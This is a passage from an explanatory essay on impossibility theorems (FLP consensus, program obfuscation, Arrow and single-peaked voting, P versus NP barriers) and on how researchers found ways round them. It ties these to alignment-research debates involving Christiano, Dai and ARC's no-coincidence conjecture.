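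Next, take any undecided state in which a message m is waiting for some machine, p. Fischer and colleagues show that m can always arrive, perhaps after some other messages, and leave the system undecided. Suppose instead that the arrival of m always settled the outcome. Both outcomes are still possible, so m must settle it on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Two moments with different outcomes must then be a single step apart. For example, the outcome is 0 if m arrives now, but 1 if another message, m′, arrives just before m.

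If m′ is for a different machine, the order can't matter, because neither machine receives the other's message. Both orders lead to the same state, and that state can't be settled on both 0 and 1.

If m′ is also for p, the outcome depends on which message p receives first. Suppose p stops responding before it receives either. The others have to allow for a crash, so they eventually decide without p. But if p was only slow, it can still receive the messages in either order. If the others chose 1, p could receive m first, which was supposed to settle the outcome on 0. If they chose 0, p could receive m′ and then m, which was supposed to settle it on 1.

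An opponent who controls the delays can therefore put the machines in a queue and give each one its oldest message in turn, always at a moment that leaves the system undecided. Every message arrives, but the run goes on forever without a decision. No machine has to crash for this to happen, because the machines are held up by having to allow for a possible crash.

Lynch later preferred a version of the proof by Bridgeland and Watro. It shows that if a protocol has an undecided starting state and works when nothing fails, it can reach a state in which one machine can determine the outcome on its own. If that machine goes silent, the others can't tell what it has decided, so the protocol can't survive a crash. She liked this version because it also describes how protocols that can't survive a crash reach their decisions. The protocols that databases used in 1985 all seemed to have a period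 in which one slow machine could hold up the rest indefinitely, and the theorem implies that every such protocol has a period like this.

### Three ways round the theorem

Researchers quickly found ways round the theorem. Lynch recalls that she and her co-authors obtained the result in late summer 1982, and they first presented it in March 1983. By August 1983, Ben-Or had a protocol that used randomness, described in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer used timing instead in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, which they presented in 1984 and published in full in 1988. When the journal paper on the theorem appeared in April 1985, its conclusion could already cite progress on both approaches. Chandra and Toueg added a third, using imperfect information about crashes, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996).

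| Assumption in the proof | What replaces it | What the solution gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are deterministic | Ben-Or lets them flip coins | They finish with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long it can take |
| Delays can be unlimited forever | Dwork and colleagues assume that delays eventually stay within some limit | They may not decide until the network settles down |
| Nobody can detect a crash | Chandra and Toueg add a detector that can make mistakes | They may never decide if the detector keeps failing |

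#### Flipping coins

In each round of Ben-Or's protocol with three machines, one of which may crash, every machine announces its value and waits until it has two announcements, counting its own. If they match, it sends a message proposing that value. Otherwise it sends a message proposing no value. It then waits for two of these second messages. If both are proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If only one is, it adopts that value for the next round. If neither is, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

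Two machines can't propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs matching announcements from two of the three machines. If one machine sees two proposals and decides, any other machine that waits for two messages must see at least one of those proposals, so it adopts the same value and decides on it in the next round.

Suppose one machine has crashed and the other two hold 0 and 1. Neither can decide yet, so each flips a coin. Half the time the coins match, and the machines decide in the next round. Otherwise they flip again. The chance that they are still undecided after 20 flips is less than one in a million.

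The opponent in the impossibility proof could work out where each order of messages would lead because the machines were deterministic. In Ben-Or's algorithm the machines flip coins, so the opponent can see everything that has happened so far but can't predict the next flip. The coins could still mismatch forever, but the probability of that is zero.

The protocol can be slow with many machines, since enough coins have to match by luck. Ben-Or says the expected number of rounds may be exponential, although it stays constant if the number of crashes is at most around the square root of the number of machines. Typical runs can be much faster. In *Distributed Consensus*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, simulated 100,000 runs with five machines and one possible fault, and found that they needed surprisingly few rounds.

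Before Ben-Or, Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin had used random choices to solve another coordination problem, in which identical machines got stuck because they all behaved the same way. The theorem showed Ben-Or a new problem where he could use the same technique.

#### Waiting for the network to settle

Real networks are rarely slow forever. Dwork and colleagues considered two weaker assumptions about delays. In one, delays always stay below a limit that the protocol's designer doesn't know. In the other, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown time. Either assumption is enough to stop the opponent, who has to keep delaying messages for longer and longer to succeed.

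Their protocol makes repeated attempts, each led by a coordinator. Suppose there are five machines. The coordinator proposes a value and asks the others to lock it. Once three machines have locked it, the coordinator can decide. If it then stops sending messages, the next coordinator needs three machines that aren't locked on some other value. Any group of three includes at least one of the three that locked the original value, so the new coordinator can't propose a different one. A machine releases its lock only when it learns that a later attempt has locked a different value.

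The machines never disagree, however badly the network behaves. They might keep trying without deciding, but once messages arrive on time for long enough, an attempt succeeds. Lynch describes the protocol as a precursor of Paxos, which applies the same idea to a continuing series of decisions. Engineers have built many variants of Paxos and use them widely.

This approach and Ben-Or's both work only if more than half the machines keep running. For example, a network fault might split four machines into two pairs. If two machines were allowed to decide alone, each pair could assume the other had crashed, and the pairs could make opposite decisions.

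#### An unreliable crash detector

Chandra and Toueg give each machine a list of other machines that it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong, and machines can be removed from it later. In the least demanding version they consider, from some point on, each crashed machine stays on the list of at least one working machine, and at least one working machine is on no other working machine's list. The lists can keep being wrong about all the other machines. If more than half the machines work, this is enough for consensus.

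In practice, each machine regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If the message is late, the others add that machine to their lists. If the message then arrives, they remove the machine and wait longer next time. This usually works on real networks, but no method can give the required guarantee if delays are unlimited, because it could then be used to solve consensus, which the 1985 theorem rules out.

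By moving the assumption about timing into the detector, Chandra and Toueg can ask exactly how much information the machines are missing. *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, by Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, proves that any detector good enough for consensus must provide at least as much information as a weak detector of this kind. A designer who wants to use less information about crashes therefore has to add something else, such as randomness, or change the goal.

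According to *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard lecture notes from 2026, neither Ben-Or's nor Chandra and Toueg's protocol is very practical, but both have many of the features that practical systems like Paxos rely on.

#### Other exits

*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey by James Aspnes, lists these three approaches and a fourth, which gives machines more powerful ways to synchronize. The original paper by Fischer and colleagues contains another, a protocol that always reaches a decision if more than half the machines are alive at the start and none crash later. So the theorem depends on a crash being possible *during* the protocol.

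Researchers can also change the goal. In approximate agreement, each machine starts with a number, such as a clock reading, and the machines have to end up with numbers that are close together. They can do this by repeatedly exchanging their numbers, throwing away the most extreme ones and averaging the rest. This works even when message delays are unlimited.

Lynch had begun thinking about approximate agreement before she and her colleagues proved the theorem, and it was one reason she thought exact agreement might be possible. People also already knew how to reach agreement when delays had a fixed limit. So the theorem only partly explains the solutions that followed, but it showed researchers which differences between these problems mattered.

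### Hiding how a program works

Software companies often distribute programs that contain secrets, such as a key for decrypting films. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. If a perfect obfuscator existed, a company could publish an encryption program containing a secret key, and anybody could use the program but not extract the key.

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They used a strict definition of success, which cryptographers call virtual black-box security. Anything that somebody can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code must also be something they could work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. More precisely, for every efficient attacker A who sees the obfuscated program O(P), there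 must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P, and

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with access to P = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the program's secrets get longer.

The proof uses two programs and two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*, chosen at random. Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and outputs 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a* for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

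An attacker who has obfuscated versions of C and D can feed the code of the obfuscated C into the obfuscated D, which will output 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, because the scrambled version still has to turn a into b.

Somebody who can only run C and D learns almost nothing. If the secret numbers are 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and C outputs 0 for all but one of them. D also outputs 0 unless it receives a program that turns a into b, which nobody can write without the secrets. So this person can't tell C from a program Z that always outputs 0. The attacker can tell them apart by giving their code to D, because D outputs 0 for Z but not for C.

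C and D can be combined into a single program, with an extra input that selects which half to run, and no obfuscator can protect that program. If D printed a and b when it received a matching program, the attacker could reconstruct the whole source code instead of learning only a single bit.

Barak and colleagues also checked several possible ways around this result. It still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited time, if the obfuscated program does only approximately the same job as the original, or if the obfuscator has to handle only some quite restricted kinds of program. But it doesn't apply to every program. Password checkers resemble C without D, and cryptographers can obfuscate them under suitable assumptions.

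#### A weaker promise

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, no efficient method should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1.

The attack with C and D doesn't work here. It distinguishes C from Z, but those programs give different outputs on input a, so the weaker goal doesn't require hiding the difference.

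A simple method achieves this goal if time doesn't matter. The obfuscator lists every program of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that does the same thing as the original, so two programs that do the same thing become identical. Unlimited time didn't help with the stronger goal, so the two goals were really different. The remaining question was whether anyone could achieve the weaker one efficiently.

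It was also unclear what indistinguishability obfuscation would be useful for. If every program of a given size that does the same task has to contain the key, an indistinguishability obfuscator might leave the key in plain view. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum gave a partial answer in 2007. Suppose there is a better obfuscator, Q. The program Q(P) does the same thing as P, so if P is padded to the same length, the indistinguishability obfuscator turns them into programs that look alike. Anything that leaks from the obfuscated P must then also leak from the obfuscated Q(P), which anyone who has Q(P) can produce. So if P is padded, the weaker method hides at least as much as Q does.

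In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five colleagues proposed the first candidate obfuscator for general programs. The same year, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to use such an obfuscator to protect a secret. They replace the key with a "punctured" version that works for every input except one, and write the correct output for that input directly into the program. The new program gives the same output as the old one on every input, so an attacker can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. But the new program no longer contains the part of the key needed to calculate the output for the excluded input. This lets cryptographers prove that the original program protects the secret too.

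Garg's candidate relied on a new mathematical tool called multilinear maps, and other researchers soon found attacks on several versions of it. For some years, cryptographers repaired constructions and broke them again. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai gave a construction that is secure if four mathematical problems are hard. One of these is solving large systems of linear equations in which every answer contains a small random error. Researchers had already studied all four problems for other reasons, so this result was much better evidence of security than the failure to break a new candidate. The security still depends on all four being hard, and a large quantum computer could solve one of them.

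#### How usable is it now?

The construction was far from useful. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, written that November, Schneier (2020) called it an amazing theoretical result but said that fairly simple calculations would take several days. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, had reached a similar conclusion when they implemented Garg's candidate and measured how its resource use grew.

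Researchers have since removed some of the slow steps. Many constructions start with functional encryption, which lets people calculate something from encrypted data without learning anything else about it, and then convert this into obfuscation, which takes a great deal of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the conversion with simpler matrix operations, so decryption now takes the most computation. The method also relies on newer assumptions than those of Jain, Lin and Sahai, so some of the speed comes from accepting less confidence that it is secure.

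Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is still not practical in 2026. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project supported by the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscation for 64 bits or more as a goal for the year and is marked 10% complete. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, Zero Knowledge's interview with the team, says that truly practical obfuscation is still a long way off. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of the overhead is unavoidable.

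Researchers found a randomized protocol for consensus within a year of the theorem. For obfuscation, they took 12 years to get from the weaker goal to a candidate, and another seven to base one on well-studied problems. In both cases the proof helped show which changes would avoid the obstruction, but it was much less useful for predicting how long they would take or what trade-offs they would involve.

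### Why solutions and impossibilities can be neighbours

The economist Amartya Sen gave a reason to expect possibility and impossibility results to lie close together, at least in social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Theorists in this field write down requirements, called axioms, and look for procedures that satisfy all of them. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen pointed out that if several procedures qualify, a theorist who wants to single one out has to add axioms until only one is left. A further axiom may then eliminate that one too, so a set of axioms that only one procedure satisfies is close to an impossibility.

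Voting between two options is a good example. Suppose a procedure has to declare a winner or a tie for any set of votes. Many procedures do this, including letting one person decide. Requiring the procedure to treat all voters equally rules that one out, and requiring it to treat both options equally rules out keeping the current policy unless two-thirds want to change it. A group could still declare a tie unless one option gets two-thirds of the votes. But if we also require that an option wins when there is a tie and one voter moves towards it, only majority rule is left, as Kenneth May proved in 1952.

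Now suppose three people are choosing the size of a park, and use majority rule for each pair of options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | medium | large |
| 2 | medium | large | small |
| 3 | large | small | medium |

Small beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats large, and large beats small. If we also require the group's ranking to be consistent, even majority rule fails, and no procedure is left. Arrow's theorem is harder to prove because its requirements are weaker. The procedure only has to avoid a dictator and follow unanimous preferences, instead of treating all voters and all options equally.

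The group's ranking is inconsistent here because the third voter puts the medium park last. If that voter preferred medium to small, everybody's preferences would be *single-peaked*, the economists' name for the condition that the Forest Service's stakeholders had to meet. Medium would then beat both small and large, and the group's ranking would be consistent. This solution drops Arrow's assumption that people may rank the options in any order, so it offers no guarantee for groups whose preferences don't fit the pattern.

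Duncan Black had published the general result for single-peaked preferences in 1948, before Arrow's theorem, so here too part of the solution was already available. Sen was more interested in giving the procedure extra information, such as how well off different people would be under each option. Arrow's framework leaves out this information because it uses only people's rankings of the options.

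Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg's result about crash detectors is also close to the edge in Sen's sense, since it identifies the least information about crashes that makes consensus possible. They were looking for that minimum, but an engineer who just needs a working protocol can assume a better detector and stay further from the impossibility, as long as real machines can provide one.

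## Does every hard problem have either a solution or a clear obstruction?

In both consensus and obfuscation, researchers proved that one version of the problem was impossible to solve and found a method for another. Christiano thinks this is fairly normal. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, once summarized his view as the claim that almost all technical problems are either tractable or intractable for a good reason. If so, researchers should look for solutions and obstructions at the same time, because one of the two searches will probably succeed.

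Taylor gives an example from statistics. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how fast tomatoes grow, using data from greenhouses between 10 and 25 °C. If it uses the model in similar greenhouses, statisticians can give good guarantees about the errors. But at 35 °C, one model might predict that growth keeps speeding up, and another that it slows sharply above 30 °C. Both fit the training data equally well, so the company can't tell from what it has which model will generalize. This obstruction also shows what would help: measurements from hot greenhouses, or some knowledge of how plants respond to heat. ARC's breaker made a similar argument about the direct translator and the human simulator, which give the same answers in every situation that people can label.

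Taylor mentioned one exception, the NP-complete problems, which include many routing and scheduling tasks. Nobody has found a fast method for them or a good argument that none exists.

Christiano's own version of the claim, in *My research methodology*, is more cautious. He said only that it was surprisingly often true for a class of theoretical problems. He didn't know how to define the class, but thought it contained almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science. He had noticed something similar in engineering, where people eventually either improve a machine such as a rocket or understand the limits that stop them. His 25–50% estimate in 2021 came largely from what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions", and he said it would be crazy to be confident based on those intuitions.

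Christiano was also somewhat encouraged that he didn't yet see a good reason why alignment should be impossible. This is weak evidence, since he said himself that very few people were taking his approach. The record from other fields may also make hard problems look more solvable than they are, since academics tend to pick problems they expect to solve. Christiano thought a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems was that nobody had stated the problem precisely.

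The advice to look for both a solution and an obstruction doesn't depend on every hard problem having one or the other. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for both formal guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones.

### Searching for a proof and a refutation together

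A computer can search for a proof and a disproof of a precise mathematical statement at the same time. It writes out every possible text in order of length and checks whether each one is a valid proof or disproof. If either exists, the computer eventually reaches it and stops. A computer that looked only for a proof would run forever if the statement were false.

The guarantee has little practical value, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters. Mathematicians have to guess which direction is more promising, and they can guess wrong for decades. In 1985 Pieter Kasteleyn proposed the bunkbed conjecture. It concerns a network of points and lines with a copy above it, like the upper bunk of a bed, and vertical posts joining some of the points to their copies. A coin flip for each line decides whether it is removed. The conjecture is that a point on the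 lower bunk is at least as likely to stay connected to any other lower point as to that other point's copy.

This seems obvious, because a path to the upper bunk also has to climb a post, but mathematicians repeatedly failed to prove it. *The bunkbed conjecture is false* (Gladkov, Pak and Zimin, 2025) then gave a counterexample with 7,222 points. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the researchers had earlier trained a neural network to look for counterexamples, but the networks of points it suggested were too large to check every outcome of the coin flips. Sampling the outcomes could have made them more than 99.99% confident in a counterexample, but it wouldn't have been a proof, and they began to doubt that the approach was worth pursuing.

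AI systems can now help with the mathematics as well. In *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, Jin (2026) refuted a hypothesis about polynomials from a 2026 conference paper. Jin credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea of the proof, which Jin checked and reorganized. Help like this could speed up the search for a solution or a clear obstruction, but some problems have neither.

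The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than there are whole numbers, although both are infinite. The hypothesis is that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that it can't be refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, by describing a mathematical universe that obeys the axioms and in which the hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it can't be proved from them either, by showing how to construct a universe that obeys them and in which it is false. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict each other. Mathematicians call such a statement *independent* of the axioms, and a computer looking for a proof or refutation from them would never stop.

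Somebody who believes Christiano's claim could reasonably answer that Gödel and Cohen found a clear reason why nobody can settle the question from those axioms. The computer could then run a third search, for a proof that the statement is independent. But this doesn't always work either. Take the statement "this program eventually halts". If the program does halt, a record of its run proves it, so a proof that the statement is independent would show that the program runs forever. If one of the three searches always succeeded, the computer could use them to find out whether any given program halts, which Turing proved is impossible. So whatever trustworthy axioms mathematicians choose, some questions will make all three searches run forever.

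### Reasons that are too long to use

Independence matters less for finite problems, because somebody could in principle try every possibility. But doing so may be the only way to show that none of them works.

Suppose a courier has to visit 30 towns exactly once each, using only one-way roads. Such a route is called a Hamiltonian path. The courier can prove that one exists by writing it down. If none exists, there may be a short reason. For example, two of the towns might have no roads out, so each would have to be the last stop. But many maps without a route have no obvious defect. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders for 30 towns, and although there are much faster methods than trying them all, the time they need still grows exponentially in the worst case. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) notes that there is no straightforward short certificate to show that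 a map has no Hamiltonian path. Hall's theorem is unusually helpful because it guarantees a short reason whenever the hiring manager's task is impossible.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The courier's problem is one of them. The class coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.) If the two classes were the same, every map without a route would have a short proof that no route exists. Most complexity theorists think the classes are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some maps have no route and no short proof that there isn't one.

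So Christiano's claim is probably false for individual maps. It is more plausible for the general problem, since a courier company that wants a fast method for every map can learn that the problem is NP-complete and that it shouldn't expect to find one.

The company can also accept a weaker kind of proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* describes a method in which a checker turns the map into a logical formula that can be true only if a route exists. Somebody with enormous computing power claims that there are zero ways to make the formula true, and the checker tests the claim with a series of partly random questions. A false claim would almost certainly lead to a wrong answer that the checker can detect. The company would then be nearly certain that no route exists, but it would not have learned why.

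### The no-coincidence conjecture

A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a random one, and ARC wants to explain this from the network's internal structure. This requires that an explanation exist, even if people can't understand it. ARC believes one does because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there ought to be an explanation.

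The explanation might fall short of a proof. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are computations on strings of 0s and 1s in which different inputs always give different outputs. ARC considers circuits that take and return 3n bits. Here, a circuit is *surprising* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

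Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The chance that none do is about e^(−2^n), or roughly 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's suggested method for generating random circuits can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of this size, so we wouldn't expect even one to be surprising by luck. But surprising circuits do exist. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

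The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, which receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every surprising circuit, some short hint makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit that isn't surprising, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% allows the verifier to accept a circuit for a "reason" that shows only that the circuit is unusual in a relevant way. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ scrambled inputs then matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so there is about a 37% chance that none does. The verifier can't easily determine which of these circuits are surprising,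 but it can accept all of them because so few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

ARC has some experimental evidence. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its researchers reported that small surprising circuits had a very obvious structure that explained them. They don't know whether this holds for larger circuits, and they said many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

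One sceptic argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, some simple program will stop after exactly 100 steps, and the only explanation may be that somebody ran it and it stopped. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't apply to facts like this. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle doesn't require a reason for any of those ten, because it covers only facts so unlikely that we wouldn't expect luck to produce even one among all the possibilities. This answers the program example, but it doesn't show that every such unlikely fact has a reason short enough for the verifier.

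#### What would refute it?

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every possible verifier fails. A commenter noticed a problem with the obvious approach, which is to find an endless family of surprising circuits that have no short hints. A proof that every circuit in the family is surprising would have a fixed length, so it could serve as the short hint for all of them. Another participant replied that it might still be possible to show that each verifier misses some surprising circuit, without identifying which one.

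The conjecture is ARC's best attempt to say precisely that striking facts have reasons, but it may be true and unprovable. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, because ARC expects that nobody can rule out a circuit that is surprising by pure luck. ARC would be content with a particular verifier that seemed likely to work. ARC said it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

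#### Progress in 2025 and 2026

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while when it published the statement. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. This makes the choice of 99% look less arbitrary, but doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

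Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved closer to real AI by studying random neural networks. They wanted these networks to behave like random functions, so that a striking property would be unlikely to arise by chance. Each artificial neuron applies a simple function to the number it receives. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a deep random network that uses ReLU, different inputs produce more similar results at each layer. With another function, tanh, the results usually become less correlated at each layer. Using an approximation for very wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the function isn't linear and its average is zero for normally distributed inputs. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output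 makes it meet both conditions.

They then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input made of 1s and −1s produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They are agnostic about whether this version is true.

However, the statement seems to need a repair. Each of the 2ⁿ such inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving only negative numbers. By the same calculation as for the circuit that leaves a third of its bits alone, about 37% of random networks should have the property by chance. No verifier can accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare again if it concerned only the first half of the output numbers. Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon its conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits were surprising, but he thought this very unlikely.

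ARC has moved to a broader conjecture. It extends the matching sampling principle from sampling to every method of estimation, provided that the structural method also has a record of how developers trained or selected the system. If this is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the idea on simple networks with random weights. They estimated a network's average output by calculating how the averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the neurons' values change from one layer to the next, rather than by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, if the required accuracy is high enough, their best method needs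 less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, their best methods had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth of the error. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would usually have included no examples of the event.

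This is progress, but random networks are a relatively easy test because training has not given them any structure. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Even among random networks, they don't yet know how to match sampling on very deep ones.

### What if alignment just costs more?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, had a different objection to Christiano's approach. He thought that aligned AIs as efficient as unaligned ones almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody is likely to find a fundamental reason why people can't build one. But he still expected aligned AI to take more time and money, for many messy reasons. An AI that has to consult a person or work out complicated human values has more parts to design, maintain and protect from attackers than one with a simple goal. Its developers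 also have to keep it aligned as they improve it.

Costs like these can add up even when no single one looks like an obstruction. If five separate requirements each make a system 8% more expensive, the total increase is 47%. Dai also doubted that a theorem could help much, because it would realistically cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

Christiano replied that he wanted a general recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI, rather than just one aligned AI. The recipe would use what the programme had already developed, such as its hardware, type of model and training algorithms, to build an aligned AI that was competitive with the programme's own. The extra work should grow more slowly than the programme, so that it takes up a shrinking share of the budget. For example, if a programme became 100 times larger, the extra work might become only 10 times larger.

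He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes and to be demonstrably hopeless for others. He already had a candidate for the second group, an AI that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest. He thought this case could well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

This makes the claim more plausible. A recipe has to work for everything a programme produces, so a single case that no recipe can handle would rule one out. Relatedly, Taylor thought that if the approach failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI is much easier than turning every unaligned AI into an aligned one, and that researchers would then be likely to run into an obstruction.

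Dai pointed out that recipes for two programmes might not be enough, because developers could combine the products of both into a more efficient unaligned AI that neither recipe could match. He thought Christiano would have to treat the whole world as one research programme. Christiano hoped to handle one technique, then another, then the two together, starting with the combinations that people seemed most likely to use. He expected that methods for each technique would often work for the combination, but he said that his plan had little chance without new abstractions.

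They didn't resolve the disagreement, but Christiano's later writing somewhat supports Dai's side. In *My research methodology* he says theory might show only that aligned training costs more by some limited factor. It would matter a great deal whether this factor was 1.01 or 101, and researchers would have to find out by experiment.

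## What happens when the obstruction itself cannot be proved?

Nearly every expert believes that the NP-complete problems, which Taylor gave as an exception, have an obstruction, but nobody can prove it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check a "yes" quickly by solving the problem again. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

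Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem. Theorists have looked for a proof since 1971 without finding one, but they have proved three barrier results, each showing that a family of techniques cannot settle the question.

### Three barriers

#### Relativization

Theorists first tried diagonalization, the technique Turing used for the halting problem. To show that some problem takes more than n² steps, they design a program that simulates each n²-step program and gives the opposite answer on some input. The new program therefore solves a problem that no n²-step program can. In the 1960s, theorists used this method to prove that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

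In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonalization alone can't settle P versus NP. They imagined giving every computer an *oracle*, a black box that solves one type of problem in a single step. Diagonalization still works with the oracle, because whenever the simulated program queries it, the simulating program can make the same query and use the answer. Theorists say that a proof like this *relativizes*.

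Baker, Gill and Solovay then described two oracles. The first solves a problem as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With this oracle, P = NP. Problems in NP need no more than a polynomial amount of memory, even if they involve questions to the oracle, so a fast program can solve them by asking the oracle.

The second oracle has a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and answers whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of a given length, say 100 bits. If it does, that string is a short proof, since anyone can check it with one question. But a program that isn't given the string has to guess among about 10³⁰ possibilities. Baker, Gill and Solovay chose the list so that every fast program gets the answer wrong for some length, which makes P and NP different with this oracle.

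A proof that relativizes would give the same answer with both oracles, so it would be wrong about one of them. A new technique must use some fact about computation that can be lost when a program is treated as a black box, such as how the program builds its answer from simple steps.

#### Natural proofs

In the 1980s theorists studied these steps using circuits, which are networks of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". Every problem in P has circuits whose size grows only polynomially, so a proof that some NP problem needs larger circuits would show that P and NP are different. Theorists proved similar results for restricted circuits, such as that a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to tell whether its input contains an odd number of 1s. They couldn't extend the proofs to general circuits.

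Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why in 1994. The known proofs all chose some property of functions, showed that no function with small circuits has it, and then showed that the function they were interested in does have it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof *natural* if:

- a computer that has the complete table of a function's outputs can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table;
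- a reasonable fraction of all functions have the property.

Most proofs meet the second condition because they look for some kind of complexity, and random functions are complex by almost any measure.

Such a test could also break codes. Cryptographers use functions that small circuits can compute with a secret key, but that look random to anyone without the key. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the inputs have 20. An attacker who can try every input gets a table of about a million outputs. Random functions often have the property and functions with small circuits never do, so the attacker could use the test to distinguish the cryptographic function from a random one. Cryptographers believe nobody can do this that quickly. If they are right, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs large circuits.

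This barrier depends on an unproved assumption, but the assumption implies that P and NP are different, so most people trying to prove this already find it plausible. To avoid the barrier, they need a proof that uses a property that is rare or very hard to test. Diagonalization avoids it because it concerns one specially designed function, but it runs into the first barrier.

#### Algebrization

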